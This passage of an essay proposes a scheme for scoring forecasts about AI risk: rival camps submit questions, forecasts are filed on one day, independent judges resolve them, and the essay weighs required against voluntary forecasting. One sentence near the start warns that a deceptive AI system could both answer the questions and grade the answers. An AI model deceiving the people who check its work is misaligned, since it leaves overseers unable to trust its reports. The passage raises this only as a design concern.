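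Using AI to interpret worldviews carries less of this risk than using it to estimate the danger, because members of a camp can correct misreadings of their view. People should still decide how the questions resolve. Otherwise a deceptive system could both answer the questions and grade the answers.

### A workable scheme

A small scheme could combine most of these remedies. Each camp would propose ten questions, and its rivals could insist on clearer wording. The organiser would keep the questions on which at least two camps differed by 20 percentage points or more, and add a naive benchmark to each. All camps would submit their forecasts on the same day, before seeing anyone else's.

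Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) shows how the result might be presented to readers. Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists, lists forecasts from experts, the Metaculus community and three AI companies side by side, with the reasons the AI systems gave. However, the group warns that the forecasts were made on different dates. Someone who forecasts a month later may look wiser only because they have read another month's news, so a single submission day matters.

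The judges should be independent of every camp. Anthropic's rules for choosing outside reviewers are a starting point, because they exclude anyone with a financial interest in the company or close personal ties to its staff. Judges of AI forecasts would also need a public record free of support for one side. They should receive a flat fee before the questions close and be able to cancel a question whose wording turns out not to fit events.

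Some questions would have to be conditional. Christiano, for example, could add a forecast that assumes a slowdown to his 50% forecast for full-speed development, and the judge would score only the one whose condition was met. Comparing the two could mislead readers, though, because governments might agree to a slowdown after seeing something alarming. Serious incidents could then be more likely with a slowdown than without one, even if the slowdown made everyone safer.

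The organiser would also pay camps a flat fee to write down what would change their minds and by how much. Christiano made a statement of this kind in 2021, when he said how much an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad would raise his probability of a sudden takeoff. After the event, the organiser would ask for the new estimate and publish it beside the old promise. People whose estimates hadn't changed could explain why. Rewarding camps for changing their estimates would be a mistake, since they would promise small changes to collect the reward.

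Claims about distant events need intermediate questions that resolve sooner. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) asked a small panel of experts what AI forecasting research should prioritise, and checking forecasts that have only partly resolved was among the top answers. A camp that expects a catastrophe by 2040 could say what it expects by 2028 and 2032, and which results would count against the larger claim. If it says none would, funders have learned something about how far its forecasts can be tested.

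### The case for keeping it voluntary

Even well-designed requirements take time to meet. Suppose a group has to update its forecasts on 50 questions four times a year and spends an hour on each update. That takes 200 hours a year, or five weeks of full-time work. A company could easily spare the time, but a researcher working alone on an unfamiliar idea might stop forecasting or abandon the idea.

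Requiring forecasts would also draw even more attention to the questions that are easiest to score. If grants depended on submitting forecasts, researchers would have another reason to study topics with frequent, clear results, such as benchmark scores, instead of the goals of AI systems.

Forced forecasts may also be worse, since people who don't want to forecast can write 50% in every box. When someone volunteers a confident, risky prediction, readers can infer how much that person trusts their own theory. That is harder to infer when forecasts are required, because the person may only be complying.

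However, a voluntary system lets the people with the most to lose stay away, as Musk did when Marcus offered to bet. Readers can draw their own conclusions from silence, but silence may do a confident and popular expert very little harm.

Whether forecasts should be required depends on who is making them. When a company uses its own forecast to decide which safety precautions to take, it should have to state a probability, a resolution date and who will judge the outcome, because the public bears some of the risk if the forecast is wrong. Funders could reasonably ask grantees for a few forecasts and pay for their time, without tying grants to the scores. For everyone else, an open invitation is probably enough, provided the organiser publishes the list of people it invited. A camp could still decline, but readers would see that it had done so when they compared its rivals' forecasts.
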